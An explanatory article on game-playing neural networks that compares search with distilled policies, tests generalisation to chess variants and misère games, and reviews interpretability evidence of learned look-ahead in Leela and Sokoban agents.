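Training on Stockfish's best move wouldn't have solved the problem in ChessBench, because the researchers chose that move from the same percentages and broke ties arbitrarily. The missing information was available, so the fault is in the target and doesn't show that a network can't learn to make progress. A simple fix is to multiply the value of a win by a number slightly below 1 for every move it takes. With a factor of 0.99, a mate in three is worth 97.0% and a mate in five 95.1%, far enough apart to fall into different intervals. Braun used a similar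 discount so that the program would finish won games sooner, and also trained the network to predict how long the game would last. The benefit of the discount remained unclear.

### Stronger networks, and training them to play alone

Searchless networks have improved since ChessBench, partly through better architecture. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a network that matched the strength of earlier searchless transformers with a thirtieth of the computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns which squares should influence one another in a given position. It can therefore connect the two ends of a diagonal as easily as two neighboring squares.

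Chessformer's strongest network has 191 million parameters and learned from games Leela played against itself with 600 simulations per move. The training target was again the distribution of the search's visits. When the network played its most probable move, it reached 2374 Elo on a scale that fixes the largest ChessBench transformer at 2299, using about 1/56 of that transformer's computation per move. When it evaluated each legal move and picked the best, it reached 2466 and solved 97.2% of the puzzles. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a released Leela network of this type also won all five games against a human rated above 2100, using a single forward pass per move.

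The top-ranked engines still use search, even with the better network available. Putting that network into the full Leela engine added over 100 Elo, and Leela later beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, though on a different scale from the searchless ratings.

Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is the wrong training for a network that will play without one. One of their two reasons is that the training target, the search's visit counts, shows which moves a searching player prefers, and the best move for a player who will search again next turn may not be the best for one who won't. For example, a sacrifice might win only if the player finds four difficult moves afterwards. The labels for forced mates in ChessBench had a similar flaw, since they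 assumed that Stockfish would play the remaining moves.

The other reason is that the training games came from players with search, while a network playing alone makes different mistakes and reaches positions that are rare in those games. DAgger addresses this problem by collecting positions from the learner's own play. But it would still label those positions with the search's moves, so it would fix the mismatch in positions and leave the training target unchanged.

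Self-play reinforcement learning can change both. Miłosz and colleagues started from Leela's released Chessformer network and had it play against itself with no search. Suppose a move takes the game from position s to position s′, and v is the network's estimate of the expected score for the player about to move, from 0 to 1. The training signal for the move is

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Since the opponent moves next, 1 − v(s′) is the expected score of the player who has just moved. Training makes a move more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The value estimates are trained on the results of finished games, passed back one move at a time. A penalty keeps the new policy from dropping moves that the original network rated highly. Without such a penalty, the network came to play one opening line almost every time.

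After 2,000 training steps, the highest-rated version was 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo stronger than the original, an expected score of about 52%. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.7%, and on forced mates in four from 77.2% to 81.1%. The small rating gain may be an overestimate, because it is the best result from many configurations.

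The improvements came almost entirely in puzzle positions where the original network had chosen a wrong move but had already given the solution a fairly high probability. In a closely related version, self-play training corrected about 41% of the wrong choices where that probability was above 0.3, and none of the 390 where it was below 0.05.

A separate experiment made a network better at solving puzzles but worse at winning games. The researchers trained the same starting network directly on puzzle solutions, and its accuracy on new puzzles rose to 96.8%, far above what self-play had achieved. But its rating fell by 258 Elo, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the decline to training on puzzle positions that didn't come from the network's own play. High puzzle accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a search's ability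 to play whole games.

Correcting both mismatches recovered only a small part of what search usually adds. Longer training might recover more, since 2,000 steps can make only small changes to a network of this size. But search also does new calculation for the position on the board, and better training targets don't give the network more time to calculate.

### Paying during training or during play

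More training can nevertheless replace some search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, then varied how much they searched during play. On the largest board, a network trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth as much compute during play.Rducing the compute used in play by a factor of 225 would require about 100 times as much for training. This trade-off holds until the search is down to a single node.

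The result surprised Jones, who had thought of computing during play as much less demanding than computing during training and hadn't expected one to replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the policy across all of them. But training happens once and benefits every later move, so extra training is worthwhile for a program that will play enough games. Jones measured this trade-off between training and search in a game small enough that the best agents, searching 64 nodes per move, matched perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth in strength with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but that doesn't establish the same trade-off in those games.

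*CHSM8* (2026) tested ChessLFM, a chess network with an optional search, and found that the search raised its rating from 1687 to 2001 but took about thirty times as long per move. Three other networks, each using a single forward pass, scored between 48% and 60% against ChessLFM with its search switched on. Better training made up for their lack of search, although ChessLFM's search was modest. Size alone was a less reliable substitute. In the same tests, the ChessBench transformer with 136 million parameters was rated 2584, while the one with 270 million was rated 2505.

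Search can also help more during training than during play. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the uses of search in MuZero across eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9-by-9 Go. They set an untrained network's score to 0% and full MuZero's to 100%.

| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
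|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets came from looking one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Only to produce training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and when playing afterwards | 100% |

A network trained with search kept about 90% of the full program's score when it played without search. During training, search improved the targets and led the program into more useful situations to learn from. Looking only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go.

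The median doesn't show how much the effect of search varied between tasks. Search during play added little in most of them, but it was crucial in 9-by-9 Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing a two-part pendulum upright. Hamrick and colleagues warn that many popular test environments may not require much sophisticated reasoning, including some that seem to, like Sokoban. A compiled policy can perform almost as well as its planner on such tasks and still be far weaker than the planner at Go.

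## What happens when the positions, the rules or the aim of the game change?

Those ratings and scores come from tasks the networks had trained on. Changing the game is a harder test of what a network has kept from its planner. A planner can work out what the change implies, but a compiled policy has only what it learned from the planner's earlier choices. Three kinds of change make different demands:

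| Change | Example in chess | What a planner needs | What a compiled policy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar positions | The pieces start on shuffled squares | Nothing, since it can search from any position | Training that generalizes, or more examples |
| Altered rules | Pawns can never advance two squares | An edited rule for generating moves | New examples from games under the new rule |
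| Altered aim | Getting checkmated wins the game | An edited scoring function | New examples from a planner with the new aim |

The planner column is strictly true only of a planner that searches to the end of the game. A chess engine usually stops searching earlier and estimates how good the resulting positions are, so anyone who changes the rules or the aim may also have to replace those estimates.

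### An imitator of Stockfish in unfamiliar positions

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on the ChessBench positions, using only Stockfish's best move as the target (*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025). The network chooses from all 1,968 moves that the notation can express, so it can choose an illegal one.

Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than normal, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same color. These positions arise only through pawn promotion and made up 0.43% of the data. The researchers then tested the network on positions of this kind and on several others it had never seen:

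| Test positions | Legal moves | Matched Stockfish's first choice | Matched one of its top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Game positions with same-colored bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
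| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% |
| Random boards of rooks and knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, shuffles the pieces behind the pawns but keeps the bishops on opposite colors and the king between the rooks. The "other" starting positions drop those two conditions. The random boards have two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights.

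The network almost always followed the rules of movement in unfamiliar positions. In the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles it made only four illegal moves, each with a pinned piece, which can't move because it shields its own king. It avoided this mistake in the other 338 puzzles that contained a pinned piece.

The quality of the moves is harder to judge. A puzzle normally has one good move, and the network did almost as well on the unfamiliar puzzles, completing the whole solution in 54.7% of them compared with 58.8% of the ordinary ones. In game positions with extra pieces, its agreement with Stockfish fell by nearly half. But a player with three queens usually has many ways to win, and the ChessBench labels didn't distinguish between forced mates, so the network couldn't learn which one Stockfish would rank first in the test. Some of the drop probably comes from the labels rather than the unfamiliar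 pieces. This problem affects the random boards even more, since White may have fifteen knights.

The network carried over opening moves from ordinary chess to Chess960. In 695 of the 959 starting positions, it advanced the d- or c-pawn two squares, a standard first move in ordinary chess. Stockfish chose those moves in only 267 positions and spread its other choices over more pawns, presumably because the best opening depends on which pieces stand behind the pawns.

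General-purpose language models have more trouble with unfamiliar boards. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested models on well-known opening positions, positions after ten random moves by each side, and boards with pieces on random squares. On the random boards, models using little or no written reasoning did no better than picking legal moves at random. Illegal moves also became much more common, although the rules are the same in every position. Written reasoning helped, but each token brought a smaller relative gain on unfamiliar boards. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have since been replaced by stronger ones.

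More varied training can fix this kind of failure. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) describes an AlphaZero program trained with a brick that always started on the same square. The program beat minimax, an exhaustive search, by 100 games to 0. When the brick started elsewhere, minimax won 100–0 without retraining. After training on both placements, the program won 100–0 in each. In a wider test of 490 games, the original program won 139, while a version trained on three placements won 443.

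### Conflicting results in Chess960

A whole game tests more than a single move, so Mészáros and colleagues also entered their network in three tournaments. It played 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to levels 0 to 4 out of 20. It also played humans and bots on Lichess.

| Game | Legal moves | Elo relative to the tournament average | Place out of six | Share of points | Lichess rating |
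|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.9% | +88 | 3rd | 61% | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | −110 | 5th | 36% | 1571 |
| Horde | 96.0% | −350 | 6th | 15% | 1178 |

The network is much weaker than the ChessBench transformer of the same size, probably in part because it learned only from chosen moves. It did clearly worse against the engines in Chess960 than in standard chess, although its Lichess ratings for the two games are almost equal. Missing opening knowledge can't fully explain the worse results against the engines, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in each Chess960 game before the network took over.

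A result from ChessBench is consistent with the tournament results. Ruoss and colleagues had their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, play Chess960 against bots on Lichess. It was rated 1539, compared with 2054 in standard chess, and they concluded that the change was too great for their models to handle.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the opponents differ. Humans rely on patterns and memorized openings, so Chess960 makes them weaker too, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. That would fit all three results, but the near parity on Lichess is also weak evidence. The network's opponents had an average rating of 1572 in standard chess, where 14% of its games were against humans, and 2041 in Chess960, where 57% were. The two rating scales also don't match, since a rating of 1550 put the network above 48.5% of players in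 standard chess, while 1571 put it above only 42.9% in Chess960.

The tournament deserves more weight because it used the same five engines in both games. The mismatch between rating scales also affects the ChessBench comparison, but it would have to be very large to account for a drop of 515 points. The network seems to get worse in Chess960, but it keeps much of its skill and still finished above the weakest engine.

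### Retraining for new rules

A rule change can remove the reason a move was good or bad. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a variant in which pawns can only advance one square at a time. Black moves a knight to a5. In ordinary chess this looks like a mistake, because White could push a pawn two squares to b4 and attack two knights at once. In the variant the pawn can't reach b4 in one move, so the knight move is sound.

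A planner that uses the edited rule will no longer find the pawn's attack, so it can choose the knight move. A policy distilled from ordinary chess would probably still avoid that move, because its input would not show that the rule had changed.

Some rule changes can take effect without retraining, because many chess programs get their list of legal moves from separate code. The main ChessBench networks depend on such a list. When Ruoss and colleagues removed it, the network's preferred move was legal in 0.5% of test positions, because training had never given it scores for illegal moves. If a programmer deleted two-square pawn moves from the list, the network would never play one, but its scores for the remaining moves would still reflect games in which pawns could advance two squares later.

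Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps on each of nine variants. They wanted to find out which rules make for balanced and interesting games, so they did not need to test an old network under new rules.

One of the nine variants changes the aim instead of the moves, by counting stalemate as a win for the player who forces it. A planner that searches to the end of the game needs only one score changed, from 0 to +1. The change made little difference to White's average result with one second per move, which was 53.0%, compared with 51.8% in ordinary chess. An ordinary chess policy might therefore do well in this variant most of the time and go wrong mainly in endgames where stalemate is possible. Good results under a new aim don't show that a policy has adapted to it if the old aim would usually lead to the same moves.

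### Did the network adapt to a new aim in Horde?

This problem affects the results in Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White wins by checkmate, and Black wins by capturing every white piece. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because it is built to play for checkmate, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, which supports chess variants. Their network could play Horde unchanged, but only because it outputs a move for every position, whatever the aim of the game.

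The network won 45 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Mészáros and colleagues write that it won 76 games as Black, but in their table of results 76 is the total for both colors. They find it striking that the network did better with ordinary pieces and a new aim than with 36 pawns and the usual aim.

However, Black is the easier side to play. When the engines played one another, Black won 613 of 1,000 games. The weakest engine won 54 of 200 games as Black against the other engines and 11 of 200 as White, a larger difference than the network's. The network's better results as Black are therefore no evidence that it adapted to the new aim.

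Mészáros and colleagues also say that the network, when playing Black, "learns the strategy that capturing pieces is advantageous". But the network had no training on Horde, and its parameters didn't change as it played. Capturing an undefended pawn is usually good in ordinary chess, so the network could have learned this preference there. Every such capture also brings Black closer to winning at Horde.

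Testing a network on positions where the two aims favor different moves would help settle the question. Suppose White has two pawns left, one guarding the other, and Black can win only by giving up the queen for the guarded pawn and then capturing the second pawn with a rook. Trading a queen for two pawns is normally terrible in chess, but here it wins. A network that regularly found such sacrifices, and avoided them in similar positions from ordinary chess, would be doing more than applying a preference carried over from ordinary chess.

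### Reversing the aim

A cleaner test would use a *misère* game, which keeps the board, pieces and legal moves of the original and reverses only the result. Losing chess, in which players try to get rid of their pieces, comes close, but its usual rules also make captures compulsory.

A policy that doesn't receive the aim as an input will give the same answer in a position after the aim is reversed as it did before. This follows from the policy's inputs. Experiments can show how badly the old choices work under the new aim, and whether the old training helps the policy learn it.

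When both players want to get checkmated, the policy's lowest-rated move isn't necessarily a good one. *An Investigation of Partizan Misere Games* (2010) warns that misère play "is not simply the reversal of outcomes". A bad move in chess is often bad because of the opponent's best reply, and an opponent who also wants to lose won't play that reply. Leaving a queen where a pawn can take it is a blunder in ordinary chess, but an opponent who wants to get checkmated may leave the queen alone.

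Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, compared networks trained on Hex and Misère Hex, in which the player who connects their two edges loses instead of winning. They trained one network for each version on an 11-by-11 board, then had the two play each other using 800 search simulations per move. Each network won none of the 300 games played in the version it had not been trained on.

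Larger boards caused far less trouble than the reversed aim. The same ordinary Hex network won every game on a 13-by-13 board against a network trained on that size. It had an advantage, though, because training runs lasted 20 hours and networks trained on larger boards completed fewer steps in that time.

The search applied the new rule in these games, so it scored finished ones correctly. But the network's priors and value estimates, which guided the rest of the search, still reflected the old aim. Changing the rules was not enough to adapt the planner, because it depended so heavily on what the network had already learned.

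The 0% result doesn't show that the network was competently pursuing the old aim, since an untrained network might have lost every game too. A comparison with a random player would help, because doing worse than random would suggest that the network's old skill was hurting its results.

That skill still helped with retraining. After 20 more hours of training on Misère Hex, the ordinary Hex network won 98% of games against a network that had trained only on Misère Hex. The retrained network had twice as much training in total, which may explain part of its lead, but extra training didn't always produce a lead. After retraining on ordinary Hex, the Misère network won 45% of its games, and a network that began on a 19-by-19 Hex board won 3% of its Misère games after retraining. The ordinary 11-by-11 network may have learned which stones were likely to connect, which matters whether a player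 wants a connection or has to avoid one.

Stating the aim in words doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) describes language models trained on chess moves with an instruction that named checkmate as the goal. The researchers repeated the training without that sentence and tested both versions on positions with a check or checkmate available in one move. They concluded that the models had learned the objective from the moves, not the instruction. They didn't test a different goal, but changing only the stated goal would probably have had little effect.

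*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) did reverse the stated aim, but in a simpler task with no moves to choose. Fourteen models that accept both images and text looked at finished boards from four games, including Connect Four, and named the winner or loser under a rule given in the prompt. They were right 67.1% of the time under the usual rule and 52.5% under the reversed rule, where guessing would give 50%. When made-up words replaced "winner" and "loser", the scores were 65.4% and 63.1%, so without the familiar words the models could apply the reversed rule almost as well as the usual one. When the prompt explained that one of the made-up words meant a favorable outcome, accuracy under the reversed rule fell to 53.5%. In further experiments, training a model on one rule made it worse at the opposite rule, while training on both improved its performance more broadly.

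## Does a network without search still look ahead?

A network that gives the same answers after someone reverses the aim of the game may still work out where its moves lead under the old aim. We can't tell from its results alone. It might play a knight sacrifice because it represents the checkmate that follows, or because sacrifices in similar-looking positions were good moves in training. To find out which, researchers examine the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output.

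### Probes and interventions

The simplest probe takes a vector of activations g, computes a score w_k · g for each possible answer k, and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights w_k but not the network. The probe might be computing the answer itself rather than extracting it from the activations, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on only the raw input, or on the activations of a network with random parameters.

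An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. Experimenters change some activations partway through a forward pass, let the network finish, and check whether the output changes as predicted. They can set activations to zero (*ablation*), replace them with activations from another input (*patching*), or push them in a chosen direction (*steering*).

The two tests can disagree, as they did in Jia and Mu's experiments. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle. One probe predicted which way the player would next move from each square. It scored 72 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, but using it to steer the network produced the intended move only 7% of the time. A similar probe for the boxes scored 86, and steering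 with it worked 49% of the time. The network evidently relied much more on the information the box probe detected.

### Future moves in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applies both tools to a Leela policy network with 109 million parameters. The network is a compiled policy because it learned from an earlier model's search results. It keeps a separate vector of activations for each of the 64 squares, and it scores a move from the final vectors of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. The researchers guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the vectors of the squares those moves involve.

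In one position that Jenner and colleagues study, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the knight never goes there.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed three kinds:

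- puzzles in which a much weaker network gave any of the player's correct moves more than 10% probability, since simple patterns might be enough to find that move;
- puzzles in which Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, since it might then be representing some other line;
- puzzles in which the weak network gave the opponent's reply less than 50%, since the third move might then depend on the reply.

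About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. The results therefore come from positions where look-ahead is especially likely and easy to detect, and they don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

Patching required a second, slightly altered version of each puzzle. A program tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept one that made Leela reject its original move but hardly affected the weak network, so that the change would matter for a subtle reason. The researchers then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered version.

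In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an average of 1.88. A drop of that size reduces a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers also patched the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square. This lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which reduces 50% to 37%.

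Some of this information travels through the transformer's *attention heads*, which pass information between squares. Each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much each square receives from every other. One head in layer 12, labeled L12H12, often sends information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting the single weight for that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

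Other heads follow the movement of a particular type of piece, including 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers blocked information from leaving that move's landing square through the heads for the type of piece that would land there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. This suggests the network uses these heads to work out what the piece will do once it arrives, such as which squares a rook on h4 would attack.

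Finally, a probe given the first move's landing square predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. The filtering made such high accuracy possible, because in an ordinary position the third move often depends on the reply, and no probe could then predict it so well.

These experiments are good evidence that a future move can influence the network's present choice, but they don't show how the network finds that move. It could start from a checkmate and look for a way to prepare it, or go through its first moves and examine a follow-up to each. It could also have learned the whole combination as one pattern, in which a pawn has to capture on g6 and a rook can then reach h4. The h4 square would still be important in that case, but a learned pattern would be less useful than search in an unfamiliar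 combination.

The sacrifices in the dataset are another reason for caution. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. Most of the effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles, where the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights. Patching the square where the opponent's reply lands also had no comparable effect, although the sacrifice works only because of that reply. The researchers aren't sure why, but suggest the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

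Erik Jenner told Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that some puzzles showed no effect, even after the filtering. He guessed that Leela always does some look-ahead but that simpler patterns often determine the move without it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found similar signs of look-ahead in 8,648 puzzles that Leela doesn't solve, where learned preferences override the correct solution.

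### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for later moves in the same network. Probes could still detect the seventh move, the player's fourth, but with low accuracy. Patching showed that the effect of a later move depended on the pattern of landing squares. The fifth move's square mattered a lot if the opponent had just captured the player's piece, and barely at all if the fifth move recaptured on the square of the opponent's reply.

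The same patterns seemed to matter whether they occurred early or late in the line, and the head L12H12 carried information back from the fifth move as well as the third. Cruz therefore suggests that the network reuses its mechanisms at different distances. L12H12 was most important in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, was more active in other lines.

A search also has to compare alternatives. To look for this, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of B's follow-up often made Leela more likely to play A, and patching that of A's follow-up often made it more likely to play B. This suggests that the network represents something about the future of both lines at once. But it may not compare their outcomes directly, because the probabilities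 of all the moves have to add up to 100%, so anything that makes B less likely automatically makes A more likely.

Jenner also described to Filan an informal test on a few puzzles in which either of two moves starts a checkmating sequence. Leela still evaluated the position as winning when the researchers intervened on one of the moves, but intervening on both lowered the evaluation by more than the two separate effects combined. A planner should respond this way when either move is enough to win, but the team never ran the test on a large set of puzzles. Cruz acknowledges that the published experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

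### A checkmate that Leela undervalued

The April 2026 study *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* followed the computation in more detail in BT4, a later Leela network. The researchers trained simpler substitutes for the network's components. These substitutes build their output from thousands of *features*, only 30 of which are active on a square at a time. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as "an opposing knight is here". By removing features one at a time, they identified the ones that affected a particular move and mapped how those features influenced one another.

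In the main example, White's queen can give immediate checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7. The move is checkmate because White's bishop on d3 supports the queen and Black's rook doesn't defend h7. The network represented and used both facts. When the researchers blocked three features from carrying the bishop's influence to h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 23.4%, and a stronger intervention on the same features reduced it to 0.7%. When they copied a feature for the rook's defensive reach onto h7, as if the rook defended it, the probability fell to 9.3%.

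A chess player would give these reasons for the move, but they alone didn't determine BT4's choice. Ablating the feature for White's own pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%. The researchers suggest that the pawn made White's position look secure and favored a more cautious move. A planner that found checkmate in one would not need to weigh it against the safety of its pieces, but in BT4 the features that favored the checkmate competed with features that favored other moves.

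Another example has the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook checkmate on h4 that Jenner and colleagues described. Features for the rook's attack were active on h4, and later features passed this information back to g6. The evidence from the two methods is more convincing than either alone, although the substitutes reproduce BT4's computation imperfectly and the study examines only a few positions this way.

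The researchers also compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by 7.1% on average, and by only 1.6% when BT4 strongly preferred one move. The researchers call this separation parallel reasoning, but it may partly reflect the network's design, which scores each move from its start and end squares. It also doesn't show that the network compares where the moves lead.

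BT4's accuracy on checkmate puzzles falls as the solution gets longer:

| Puzzle | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| Mate in one | 99.6% |
| Mate in two | 97.0% |
| Mate in three | 89.0% |
| Mate in four | 77.6% |
| Mate in five | 70.7% |

An exhaustive search to the required depth would solve them all. We would expect the decline from look-ahead of limited depth, but longer patterns are also rarer and harder to learn, so pattern recognition could produce it too.

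### Planning without a planner as teacher

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban from reward alone. It had no planner to imitate, and its designers gave it no search procedure or model of the game. In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's network keeps some activations from one turn to the next and repeats its computation three times per turn.

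The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the raw board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time, and the network replaced some when a route turned out to be blocked.

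To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then used vectors from the probes to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent, or a box, toward the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, when the route was its own, and in 56–81% when it was a box's. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 28–34% and 4–32% of cases, respectively. This is stronger evidence than the Leela studies provide, because changing the plan made the agent carry out a specific different plan. Jenner told Filan that the Leela team had no such result, and that subtracting a probe's vector often hurt Leela's performance but so did other changes of similar size.

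Extra time also improved the plans. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five turns at the start of a level, the paths in its activations better matched the ones it later followed. In a similar agent, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six such turns raised the success rate by 4.7%. This helped the agent avoid pushing the first box too early in levels where doing so could block the rest of the solution. The agent sometimes gained time on its own by walking in circles before a push it couldn't undo. Its plans changed 60% faster during these walks than at other times.

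A network can thus learn to plan internally without inheriting this from a teacher. Leela's visit-share targets contained no lines of play, so the network had to develop any look-ahead itself. Finding look-ahead in a compiled policy therefore doesn't show that training passed on the planner's reasons. The Sokoban result also doesn't show that every capable network learns to plan. That network's layout matches the grid of the game, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

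### Is there an objective that someone could change?

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which means generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. In 2024 they could not find a value for each plan in the Sokoban network, and they concluded with low confidence that it did not search in this sense.

A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained much of the mechanism. The network has sets of activations, called channels, that cover the whole grid. A high activation at a square in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The network's weights extend these activations into paths, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other.

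When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier turns, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the remaining channels. After they strengthened the weights that extend paths, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones. This way of extending paths is much closer to a general procedure than anything researchers have found in Leela, although it works only for moving things around a grid.

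The network's preference for short routes shows how an objective can affect behavior without being stored separately. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for each step, but the path activations don't record this penalty. The network usually chooses the shorter path because that path is the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. In an ordinary planner, a programmer could remove the preference by setting the step penalty to zero, but here it comes from the way the network builds its plans.

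The targets are easier to change because the network has channels that represent their locations. If someone moves a target on the board, the plan can change with it, but the aim is still to put boxes on targets. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and that its path activations resemble estimates of value. However, they did not isolate a representation of the aim that someone could reverse to make the agent keep boxes off the targets.

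The Leela studies did not test for an objective of this kind. Finding one would require an intervention that made the network use its look-ahead to play well under a different aim, such as getting checkmated. Losing at ordinary chess would not be enough evidence, since an intervention that only damaged the network's play could also make it lose.

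## Can search correct the policy that guides it?

A game program normally adds a search to its policy network, whatever look-ahead the network itself contains, and the search can find a better move than the one the network ranks highest. But the network's priors influence which moves the search tries. A move with a very low prior may get no visits, and the search can't identify a good move without trying it.

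### How a low prior hides a move

Under AlphaZero's selection rule, an untried move with prior p gets a bonus of c · p · √N, where c is a constant and N is the number of visits to all moves in the position. The bonus grows as the program visits other moves. Let Δ be the gap between the leading move's value and the value the program assumes for the untried one. The program first tries the move when c · p · √N exceeds Δ, which means

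N > (Δ / (c · p))²

With a value gap of 0.3 and c = 1.5, this gives:

| Prior | Simulations before the first visit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 400 |
| 0.001 | 40,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4 million |

Because of the square, a prior ten times lower requires a hundred times as many simulations.

The formula is approximate. It leaves out the leading move's own bonus, which is tiny after thousands of visits, and it treats c and the values as constant. In Leela, c rises slowly during the search, so neglected moves are tried somewhat sooner. The gap also depends on the value assigned to an untried move, which has no average yet. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaZero as giving such a move a value of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the gap large whenever the leading move looks good.

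One visit may not be enough either. Suppose a sacrifice keeps looking 0.3 worse than the leading move until the search has examined it ten times. The program divides the bonus by 10 for the tenth visit, so N must be a hundred times larger than for the first. With a prior of 0.001, that takes 4 million simulations.

### A loop that keeps a move hidden

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. With the same gap and the same c, a move with a prior below about 0.7% would get no visits in those simulations. Its visit share would be zero, so training would lower its prior further, and the next network would guide search away from it even more strongly.

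*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* identifies this as a weakness of visit-count targets, which improve only for moves that the search has tried at least once. An untried move's prior can still rise, because the network uses the same parameters in every position. A sacrifice can raise the prior of similar sacrifices in other games, but only after it has worked in one.

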